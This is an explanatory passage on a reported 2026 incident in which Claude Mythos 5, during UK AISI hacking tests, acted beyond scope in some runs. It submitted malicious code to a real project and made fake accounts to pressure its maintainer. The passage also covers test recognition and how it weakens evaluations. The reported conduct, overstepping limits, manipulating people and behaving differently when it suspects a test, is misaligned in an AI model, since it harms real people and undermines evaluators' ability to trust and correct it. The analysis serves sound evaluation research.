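A July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why this matters. The institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious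 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted.

The model may have been willing to attack real people, or it may have believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the original test. As in the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid.

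AISI also reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed nobody was real, this information should have lowered the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

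This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, but it is not conclusive. The model could have taken the statement that the target was real as part of the simulation, and its answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes in the middle of a long task.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Training and awareness changed together, like the coin and the end of the level.

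Comparing the runs in which a newer model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is the "see" half of a do-see test. Something hidden, such as how closely the model examined its surroundings, could affect both what it says and whether it attacks. A better experiment would use the same model throughout and randomly add or remove the clues that make the scenario look artificial. If removing the clues makes the model mention a test much less often but attack no more often, better training becomes the more likely explanation. This experiment would still miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

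Test recognition greatly increases the number of trials needed to trust good behaviour. Suppose one candidate agent always behaves well, while another behaves well in tests that it recognises and misbehaves in half of all other runs. The table gives the number of runs without misbehaviour that it takes to favour the first agent by 99 to 1, if the second recognises each test independently:

| Chance that the second agent recognises a test | Runs needed |
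|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 917 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Assuming that runs are independent is optimistic. If something in the environment reveals the test, the agent may recognise it in every run, and the tester needs a more realistic environment rather than more trials.

Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because an agent that only pretends to be good in tests has no reason to misbehave in one it recognises. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model's claim that the people involved weren't real could excuse any result.
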